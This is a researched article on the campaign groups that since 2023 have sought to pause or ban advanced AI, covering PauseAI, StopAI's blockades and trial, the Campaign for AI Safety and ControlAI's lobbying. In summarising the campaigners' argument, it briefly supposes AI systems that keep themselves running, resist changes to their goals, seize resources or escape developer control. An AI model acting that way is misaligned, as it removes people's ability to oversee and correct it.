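# Founders and leaders of the movements to pause or stop AI since 2023

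## The 2023 pause letter and the first campaign groups

Since 2023 a handful of campaigners have founded organisations that demand a halt to the most advanced AI development. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands, and Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI, also in the United States. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in Britain, and Nik Samoylov ran the Campaign for AI Safety in Australia. All of them argue from extinction risk, the possibility that AI escapes human control and kills everyone. They disagree about what governments should forbid, for how long, and which tactics campaigners may use.

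The movements target frontier AI, which means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the work of building stronger ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. A pause would halt frontier AI development until someone has shown it to be safe, and supporters usually want a treaty to impose the pause. A ban has no planned end. StopAI wants a ban on AGI, and ControlAI wants one on superintelligence.

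### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

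The letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. Nine days after it was published, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted neither a halt to all AI research nor the withdrawal of products already on the market. The institute also thought a pause was feasible, and it listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities) as precedents.

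By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Connor Leahy, head of the start-up Conjecture, from which ControlAI later emerged.

No pause followed. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a shorter text that asked for less. Its single sentence of 22 words called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* put the number of signatories at over 350, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Signing did not commit executives to stop training larger models,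 and Altman continued to do so. The Future of Life Institute later returned with a stronger demand, and in October 2025 it reported almost 65,000 signatures on a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### From extinction risk to a halt

Loss of control was one worry among several in the letter, next to propaganda and lost jobs. The campaign groups made it the centre of their case. A campaigning website, *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction*, has one of the fuller versions of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

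1. AI will probably come to surpass people at achieving goals. Leading developers say they are aiming for this, and no known law of physics stands in the way.
2. Nobody writes an AI system's goals into it directly. Engineers choose a measure of performance, start from billions of random numbers, and let an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjust those numbers until the score rises. They cannot read off from the numbers what the system has come to pursue.
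3. Nobody knows how to make the goals safe. Researchers would have to specify goals that stay harmless when a far more capable system pursues them ("outer alignment"). They would also have to make sure that training produces those goals, and not others that happened to go with a high score ("inner alignment").
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and prevent changes to what it wants. A system with the wrong goals would therefore clash with people without bearing them any malice.
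5. In such a clash the more capable side wins, and people get no second attempt.

The conclusion is that large training runs must stop until scientists consider it safe to continue. This depends mostly on the claims about goals. A reader who thinks engineers can find and correct bad goals in weaker systems, then apply the same fix to stronger ones, can accept every other claim on the list and still see no need for a halt.

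Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't settle whether to stop it. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a 2024 discussion among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), one participant objected that the case for a pause works only for people who put the odds of extinction extremely high and see an indefinite pause as the only way to avoid it. The objection seems too strong against a short pause, which should be judged by how much it lowers the odds and what is lost by waiting. If everyone's life is at stake, most people would accept a six-month delay to lower the odds from 5% to 4%. The objection has more force against a halt with no fixed end, because the losses in medicine and growth mount every year, while the benefit depends on safety research that may never succeed.

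### Meindertsma and the protests of 2023

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur and head of a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold to do so because he could no longer ignore the risk, according to the group's *About Us* page. The letter inspired PauseAI's central demand, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. PauseAI has since become an international federation of national groups, coordinated by PauseAI Global.

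PauseAI describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Samoylov, who followed the new group closely from Australia, recorded a placard that read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all." However, PauseAI dates the Brussels protest to 23 May on its own list of protests, which also includes two earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. By "first", PauseAI may mean the first protest that Meindertsma's own circle organised.

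In June supporters gathered at the United Nations building in New York, in Melbourne, and twice in Parliament Square in London, where on 29 June they urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to pause AI development. On 13 and 18 July they stood outside the British Foreign Office and, as the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported, called on the UN Security Council to impose a global pause on the largest training runs. The council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July. A protest in The Hague followed on 11 August.

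On 29 September Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's San Francisco office against the company's release of model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. PauseAI lists the protest but notes that it was not officially a PauseAI event. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) announced gatherings for the international protest of 21 October in San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels and The Hague, and others in Italy and Germany. The year's last protest was on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the English estate where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit.

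These events were small, but over the six months the protesters increasingly chose seats of government over company offices. That fits PauseAI's demand, which no company can grant.

### A treaty enforced through chips

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times but kept its basic structure. In the October 2024 version, it asked the summits that began at Bletchley to produce a treaty for all UN member states to sign (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before a large training run, and again before releasing the model, after testers had checked it for dangerous capabilities.

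Approval would be necessary for any new model above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A much harder rule would apply to general-purpose systems that crossed any one of three lines:

- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation);
- abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's.

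Nobody would be allowed to train such a system without a guarantee of its safety. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4 had scored about the same. Narrow systems, such as software that helps diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

PauseAI calls the pause temporary, but it also writes that aligning AI with human aims may be impossible, and that in this case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause therefore has a condition for ending but no end date, and it could become a ban without anyone deciding on one.

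PauseAI's plan relies on hardware for enforcement, because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips. PauseAI points out that the chip supply chain has only a small number of firms, so inspectors would have few places to watch. It would have them track chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and financial flows, and reward whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a separate treaty plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, also relies on the need for these chips. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Meindertsma developed hardware-based enforcement further with Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a design for a "Compute Pause Button"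 that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power.

PauseAI admits that chips will not be a bottleneck forever. It expects a time when someone could train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. For that time, it suggests limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computer hardware. These limits would greatly affect university research and the chip industry, and the signatories of the 2023 letter had not asked for anything like them.

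The main objection to the scheme is that a state or company may defect, by cheating or by never signing, and take the lead that the others gave up. PauseAI grants that no country or company will sacrifice its competitive advantage for long while rivals carry on, so it wants a global pause that relies on inspection rather than trust. By 2025 it had also lost patience with the summits, which had produced nothing binding, and it asked for a new, faster treaty process that involved both the United States and China and gave no single country a veto. As an incentive to join, PauseAI (2026) added that a large enough coalition of signatories could block the release of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its makers had given it. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a 2026 petition that PauseAI Australia backed, includes joint sanctions on violators.

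This works better against a signatory that cheats than against a great power that never joins. Inspectors can find a data centre, but they cannot enter a country that refuses them. Withholding chips from such a country works only while the states that control chip production stay in the treaty. PauseAI also urges the United States, or California alone, to pause at once, because nearly all the leading companies are there. That advice fits poorly with its view that nobody will hold back alone for long.

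### Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety

While PauseAI protested in the street, Nik Samoylov tried to find out which words would persuade people. *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), a press release from the Australian polling company Roy Morgan, describes Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety as an association that wanted to improve public understanding of AI's dangers and encourage regulation. The campaign's newsletters more bluntly called for a moratorium, Samoylov's usual word for a pause.

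In an early update from the Campaign for AI Safety, Samoylov explained that supporters contributed arguments for a moratorium, surveys measured how convincing each one was, and the results would go into a handbook on communicating extinction risk. The campaign also used surveys to test billboards. Respondents, especially older people, reacted badly to the phrase "God-like AI". According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans in these tests and "superintelligent AI" worked better on Democrats.

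Ben's Bites was summarising the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who presented the tests as part of an "AI panic campaign". The campaign replied that Weiss-Blatt had cherry-picked screenshots from its website. Political campaigns routinely test slogans, and doing so has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The criticism does apply to any campaigner who picks a phrase because it alarms people, without considering whether it is accurate.

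The campaign had very little money for advertising. Samoylov placed a trial radio advertisement on two stations in Cairns, a city in Queensland, and concluded that it had to mention AI several times for listeners who tuned in halfway through. Billboards went up in San Francisco and later in London. The account held $2,073.24 at the time of the Cairns trial, less than the campaign spent in a week, and AUD 37.33 at the end of the financial year on 30 June 2023. One sympathetic reader of the Cairns update feared that mass outreach might damage later efforts but liked the message testing.

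Much of the remaining work went into government consultations. In *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, Samoylov (2023) listed American, British and Australian inquiries that the campaign planned to answer. The campaign sent submissions to Britain's competition regulator, to the British government on its AI policy paper, and to the Australian and Canadian governments. In Australia it filed a second submission to counter Google's arguments on copyright and AI training. It also ran a student competition to draft a moratorium treaty and received 43 entries.

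Samoylov's petition to the Australian House of Representatives, numbered EN5163, had 53 signatures in late June and a final total of 69 when it closed in July (Samoylov, 2023, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*). The House received the petition on 31 July and referred it to Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, who had 90 days to respond. No reply from Husic has been found. A British petition that the campaign promoted, *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, closed in December with 145 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. So few signatures could not shift the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable to discuss.

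The campaign's poll with Roy Morgan drew more attention, and several Australian news outlets reported it. Of 1,481 Australians who answered by text message in August 2023, 57% thought that AI creates more problems than it solves, and 20% saw a risk of human extinction from it within two decades. Samoylov took the result as a reason to ban dangerous AI immediately. The answers only partly support him, because four in five respondents saw no such extinction risk, and those who thought AI a net problem mostly mentioned jobs, weak regulation and misuse. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported higher figures of 65% and 25%, but no evidence links the rise to Samoylov's work.

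The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) published its last known update in late October 2023. It announced a small set of London billboards and asked for donations to pay for advertisements before the Bletchley summit. No known source records when or why the campaign stopped, or what became of it. Lack of money is a plausible reason, but this is only a guess.

### The five organisations compared

The groups differ most sharply over whether to break the law. StopAI practises civil disobedience, openly breaking the law without violence, and accepting arrest, to make a political point. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, Kirchner and Reichstadter founded StopAI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action. Defendants in such cases may plead the necessity defence, arguing that their crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. What StopAI does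 also matters to lawful groups, because a movement's more extreme groups can help or harm its moderate ones. Scholars of protest call this the radical flank effect. ControlAI, which began in October 2023 according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, holds no demonstrations.

| Organisation | Founder | Year | Demand | Main tactic | Breaks the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
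| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | 2023 | Pause on frontier AI, by treaty | Lawful protest | No |
| Campaign for AI Safety | Nik Samoylov | 2023 | Pause ("moratorium") on advancing AI capabilities | Message testing, advertising, submissions to governments | No |
| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti | 2023 | Ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers, advertising | No |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | By 2024 | Pause on frontier AI, by treaty | Lawful protest, lobbying | No |
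| StopAI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | 2024 | Ban on AGI | Civil disobedience, including blockades | Yes, openly |

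## StopAI: blockades, the 2025 split and the trial

Before StopAI, Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, had organised protests under the name "No AGI", including one with PauseAI US in February 2024. Reichstadter had been breaking the law for other causes for years. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, a few weeks after a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance* that the two met through PauseAI and bonded over direct action, which PauseAI does not allow.

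Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave Goldman a blunter version, quoted in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026): "I kicked them out." Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, mentions no expulsion. Some accounts name Derek Allen as a third co-founder, but neither Morgan nor Goldman mentions him.

### A permanent ban and the case for breaking the law

StopAI wants an internationally binding ban on both AGI and superintelligence. In an interview in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Kirchner argued that nobody can prove that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever. He said people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and a smarter system might eventually pursue a goal that leads to ours.

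If Kirchner is right that proof is impossible, PauseAI's pause would never end either, and the two groups differ only in how openly they admit it. A critic can accept that and still reject the ban, since nobody has such proof for any powerful technology, and regulators normally ask how likely and how bad the harm is. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner also objected to AI taking over scientific discovery and people's jobs. That objection would apply even to AGI that posed no risk of extinction, so it supports a ban better than a pause.

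StopAI argues on its website that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. The group took ideas from Gene Sharp's 1973 handbook of non-violent action, which covers sit-ins, obstruction and seeking imprisonment. Morgan compares StopAI's approach with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

This argument depends largely on having "enough people", and StopAI never did. In December 2025, KQED described it as mostly a small group who had once shared a house in West Oakland. A group that small cannot stop a company's work by sitting in front of its doors, but it can get arrested and hope that the arrests draw attention.

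### Blockades, a hunger strike and a subpoena

StopAI lists three blockades in the autumn of 2024. On 12 September members blocked the road outside OpenAI's building on Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter, and the group expected a trial in January 2025.

StopAI went back to Third Street before any trial took place. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, and several members sat down in front. The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* reports that OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and that officers cited them and cut the chain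 when they refused. It was a Saturday, and KQED noted that the offices were closed.

Reichstadter's hunger strike began on 1 September 2025 outside Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the extinction risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. After fainting, Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to the SF Standard (2025). Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. The strikes got press coverage, but neither company responded.

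StopAI's best-known moment came in early November 2025, when a man walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena. Altman was being interviewed alongside the basketball coach Steve Kerr. StopAI claimed credit, but the man was an investigator for the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer. The office said in a statement, reported in Futurism's *Legal Trouble*, that Altman was a potential witness in a criminal case and that it had already tried to reach him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. The defendants wanted him to testify about the dangers of OpenAI's work.

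### November 2025

On 28 October StopAI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall wanted a more hopeful message because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner wanted to keep leading with warnings of extinction. Much of the account of what happened next depends on statements by Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher and StopAI organiser.

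| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 16 November | Kirchner argues about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walks out of a planning meeting. Later he asks for access to the group's money. Hall refuses, and Kirchner allegedly hits him several times in the head. | Hall's account. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Hall to hospital, and Hall showed a reporter his discharge form. |
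| Monday 17 November | Kirchner apologises but allegedly tells Hall that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members call the police, and nothing comes of it. | Hall and Kaufmyn |
| Thursday 20 November | Members have their last contact with Kirchner, in the evening. | StopAI's statement |
| Friday 21 November, before 4 a.m. | Kirchner posts on X that he is no longer part of StopAI. | The post |
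| Friday morning | Members find Kirchner's home unlocked and empty. | StopAI's statement |
| Friday | Kirchner misses a court hearing, and Judge Maria Evangelista issues a warrant for his arrest. | Court proceedings reported by KQED |
| Friday, just before 11 a.m. | Police receive an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later tells staff in San Francisco to stay inside. | Call data and internal messages reported by WIRED |
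| Saturday 22 November | StopAI publicly accuses Kirchner of assault, announces his expulsion and disavows him. | The statement |

Morgan writes that the lockdown followed a call to the police by a StopAI member, who warned that Kirchner might endanger people at AI companies. The lockdown therefore does not independently confirm that Kirchner made a threat. OpenAI's security team told staff that day that it saw no sign of "active threat activity".

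The accounts also conflict on how serious the danger was. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and a police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. StopAI wrote the next day that it knew of no specific threat. It had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one, but his behaviour had made Hall fear he might look for one. No published evidence shows which account is right.

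PauseAI and PauseAI US both disowned Kirchner. PauseAI US said it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded, though it acknowledged the joint protest with "No AGI" in 2024.

Nobody is known to have seen Kirchner since. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* described Hall searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for two and a half weeks. Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were gone, and friends thought he might be camping. He was still missing in June 2026, when Kaufmyn asked him, on a livestream outside City Hall, to get in touch. The warrant concerns his missed hearing in the blockade case. No known report mentions charges over the alleged assault or the alleged threats, or any public response from Kirchner to either allegation.

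### Reichstadter's departure

In April 2026, days after an alleged firebomb attack on Altman's home, StopAI announced that both founders had been removed in 2025. It gave no reason for Reichstadter's removal. Morgan had written two months earlier that he "left" in August 2025 amid internal disputes. No known source explains what the disputes were about, and no account by Reichstadter himself has been found.

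If August is correct, the hunger strike was not a StopAI action, although Levy (2025), a KALW radio reporter, counted it among the group's protests. Either way, the break was not complete. Reichstadter stood with Kaufmyn at a press conference before the hearing of 21 November. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, for allegedly violating a court order to stay away. When Kaufmyn's trial opened the following June, Reichstadter spoke at StopAI's press conference, and a local reporter described him as currently affiliated with the group. StopAI may have had good reason to stress its distance from him in April 2026, but its statement is hard to reconcile with how the group and Reichstadter behaved before and after it.

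### The necessity defence

The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI's doors but planned to argue that the danger from AI justified it. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction on this defence, *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), lists six elements, and a defendant must show that each is more likely true than not. A judge has to instruct the jury on the defence only if substantial evidence supports it.

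Two earlier cases made that unlikely. In *People v. Weber*, a San Diego court ruled on people convicted after protests against nuclear weapons at a defence contractor and a submarine base. Judge Milkes (1984) held that necessity requires an immediate, imminent danger and that the protesters had lawful ways to object. He reasoned that if a general fear were enough, hungry people could loot markets.

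The appeal court whose district includes San Francisco issued the second ruling on 30 April 2026, weeks before the StopAI trial. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that the court refused the necessity defence to Wayne Hsiung, who had led activists onto poultry farms. They had hired a vet, consulted lawyers and trained volunteers long in advance, which undermined any claim that they were acting in an emergency.

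Measured against the six elements, the StopAI case looks like this:

1. **An emergency threatening significant harm.** Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. That is a forecast, and the 1984 court had refused to treat even nuclear war as imminent, though the weapons already existed. StopAI had also announced a necessity defence for its earlier blockades before it chained the doors in February 2025, so it plainly had time to plan.
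2. **No adequate legal alternative.** The police offered one on the spot, a few feet away. PauseAI had been protesting lawfully for almost two years. The defendants could reply that lawful protest had failed to stop anything, but an alternative can be adequate in law without succeeding.
3. **No greater danger than the one avoided.** This favours the defendants. Chained doors can trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed, and extinction is worse than almost any accident at a locked door.
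4. **A genuine belief that the act was necessary.** Nobody seriously doubts that they feared extinction. Whether they thought that a chain on a closed office would prevent it is less clear, since they also said that they wanted the trial to raise awareness.
5. **A reasonable person would have believed the same.** Geoffrey Hinton, whom StopAI members often cite, has put the chance that AI wipes people out at 20%. Altman himself has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Such statements make the fear reasonable. They do much less to show that blocking a door was a necessary response to it.
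6. **No substantial contribution to the emergency.** The defendants had not built the systems they feared, so they meet this easily.

The case fails most clearly on the first two elements, and more expert testimony about AI would not have fixed the second. Hsiung's appeal left activists another defense, because the court held that he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly but wrongly believed the law permitted his trespass. Such a belief can defeat a charge that requires intent to interfere with a business, like the one Kaufmyn faced. No known report covers whether her lawyer raised this defense.

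### Kaufmyn's trial and jail term

The trial was postponed from November 2025 to December, then January, and finally June 2026. By then the defendants had lost the Altman subpoena. StopAI members blamed Kirchner's absence from the hearing where the court was due to discuss it. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported only that a court had quashed the subpoena in December and that Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again.

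Kaufmyn stood trial alone, for the February 2025 blockade. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kirchner is missing, and no verdict against Reichstadter is known.

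StopAI had promised that, for "the first time in human history", a jury of ordinary people would consider the extinction threat from AI, but it is unclear whether this jury did. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, so the jurors heard at least some evidence about the danger. But no known report says whether Begert told them that they could acquit on grounds of necessity. If he didn't, they had to decide only whether Kaufmyn blocked the doors, which she admitted. Kaufmyn said the verdict "made me disappointed in humans", but even jurors who shared her fears might have had to convict her. In the 1984 nuclear cases, one of the two juries received a necessity instruction and still convicted.

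Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which Mishaan expected her to serve seven. Some of the nuclear protesters had received six months. Kaufmyn also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and either pay fines and fees or work them off through 128 hours of community service. She was due to enter jail on 14 August 2026. In an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she warned that AI might eventually kill everyone, but spoke more about surveillance, war and lost jobs. The programme introduced her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI development.

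The blockades had mixed success in attracting publicity. The subpoena made national news, and the jail term got Kaufmyn national broadcast coverage. But only one news outlet came to StopAI's press conference on the opening day of the trial, where about 20 supporters had gathered. Kaufmyn has since turned her attention to the city's supervisors, whom she hopes to win over because she thinks legislators are the ones who have to stop the companies.

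### Does talk of extinction breed violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier criticised Samoylov's message testing, saw the November lockdown as a warning. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* drew a similar lesson from Kirchner's case.

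StopAI's organisers reply that non-violent groups give frightened people an alternative to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five co-leaders, said that the attack on Altman's home made such organising "all the more important". StopAI also wrote that the suspect had once asked on its public forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would. The group enforced its rule, but this did not prevent the attack he is accused of carrying out later.

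Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more likely to feed resentment. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) adds that many people are angry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs and the environment.

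The evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim is thin. It consists of a few individuals, one of whom is not known to have hurt anyone outside his own group, and includes no comparison with the many people who heard the same warnings and did nothing violent. Campaigners are also not the only source of the idea, since Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Still, people inside StopAI shared some of the worry. After Kirchner's disappearance, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn said the group did not want its message to be "all doom", and members of Extinction Rebellion began to mentor the group on how activists can look after each other.

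Ellen was right to single out the date. To plead necessity, the defendants had to claim that catastrophe was close and that no lawful means could prevent it. Someone who believes both claims has little reason to do no more than chain a door, unless they also think violence is wrong in itself or would make a ban less likely. StopAI holds that non-violent resistance is "the only answer", but neither claim supports that commitment, and a short deadline makes it hard to sustain.

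## ControlAI's campaign to persuade lawmakers

ControlAI has focused on politicians since late 2024. Its staff ask legislators for meetings, tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask for their public support.

### From deepfakes to a ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti worked on AI policy at Conjecture, Connor Leahy's start-up, before founding ControlAI in 2023. That year he argued in TIME that preventing extinction would take strong international coordination.

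ControlAI's first campaign, ahead of the Bletchley summit, urged governments not to endorse further scaling, which means training ever larger models. The group then criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act and campaigned for laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), according to its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). ControlAI says it ran short campaigns at first to get funding started, and later raised money for a long one on superintelligence.

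ControlAI's deepfakes campaign still draws criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, called it misleading, said it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that ControlAI mostly wanted to slow AI down. ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour denied that it was misleading. The campaign page had given its reasons, including fraud and sexual images made without consent. ControlAI's leaders have also been accused of "strategic conflation" of extinction risk with other issues. Miotti answered with a dated list of public statements about extinction, starting with Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023, and asked for specific examples of wrongdoing. The list shows that ControlAI did not hide its main worry, but not whether supporters of the deepfakes campaign knew about it.

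In October 2024 Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence. ControlAI also wrote briefs on what individual countries could do at once. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists four measures:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a ban on dangerous capabilities and on precursors of superintelligence, such as AI that automates AI research or hacking;
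- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- licences for advanced AI development.

The ban on precursors matters because inspectors may not recognise superintelligence until someone has built it. An AI that does AI research could speed up the last steps towards superintelligence, and one that hacks well could escape its developers' control.

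The duty on companies is harder to apply because it requires a reliable test of what an AI will not do. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A regulator would therefore have to either refuse permission for almost any powerful system or accept weak evidence.

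ControlAI has set no end date for the ban, but Miotti does not rule out that people could one day build superintelligence safely under better institutions. He thinks any attempt would first require a global ban.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI launched its Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025, after a trial run in Britain, and invited anyone to follow it. In practice it has five steps:

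1. Write to a legislator without waiting for an introduction.
2. Explain the extinction risk in plain words, citing the scientists and company heads who have warned of it.
3. At the end of the meeting, ask the legislator to endorse a written statement publicly.
4. Use the list of supporters to win over the next legislator. Staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could start by pointing to dozens of British names.
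5. Ask supporters to do more, such as give a speech, table an amendment or introduce a bill.

ControlAI models its campaign on a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from each stage to the next. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that they can give a new graduate such a number and say "make it go up". They first counted endorsements, then added a harder measure, which was the number of public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers they had briefed.

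ControlAI runs this campaign because it believes "awareness is the bottleneck". In more than 300 meetings, it found that no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of the lawmakers. It blames experts who understate in public how worried they are in private. It also avoids raising other complaints about AI, because it thinks a lawmaker who merely dislikes AI will settle for half-measures.

Some LessWrong readers fear that the briefings could backfire. Elon Musk heard the warnings about AI early and helped found OpenAI, and a politician who learns how powerful superintelligence would be might likewise want to get it first. Miotti and his co-authors reply that nobody gains from a technology that kills everyone, so rival countries share an interest in stopping it. That argument works for a politician who believes that nobody can control superintelligence, though one who thinks control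 is difficult but possible could leave the briefing with a reason to race.

Miotti and his co-authors put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say these estimates come mostly from gut feeling.

ControlAI's present funders are hard to identify. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, lists no disclosed major funders and mentions an attempt to raise £1 million. In the United States, ControlAI is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby freely and need not name its donors publicly. Miotti has criticised the AI industry's spending on influence, so it is fair to ask who pays for his own lobbying.

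### How many British lawmakers said yes

In the trial run, ControlAI won over more than 20 parliamentarians in under three months, more than a third of those it had briefed. The total passed 100 in December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*) and reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", so growth may have slowed.

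ControlAI reports that 48.5% of the lawmakers it briefed went on to sign, excluding those who signed by email or before their meeting began. Dividing all 125 endorsements by the 160 meetings gives 78%, which overstates the effect of the briefings because it includes those lawmakers. If each meeting was with a different lawmaker, about 78 signed because of a briefing and about 47 signed some other way. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails, which account for perhaps five to ten of those 47.

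About half is still a high rate for a request from strangers, but it covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. They were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

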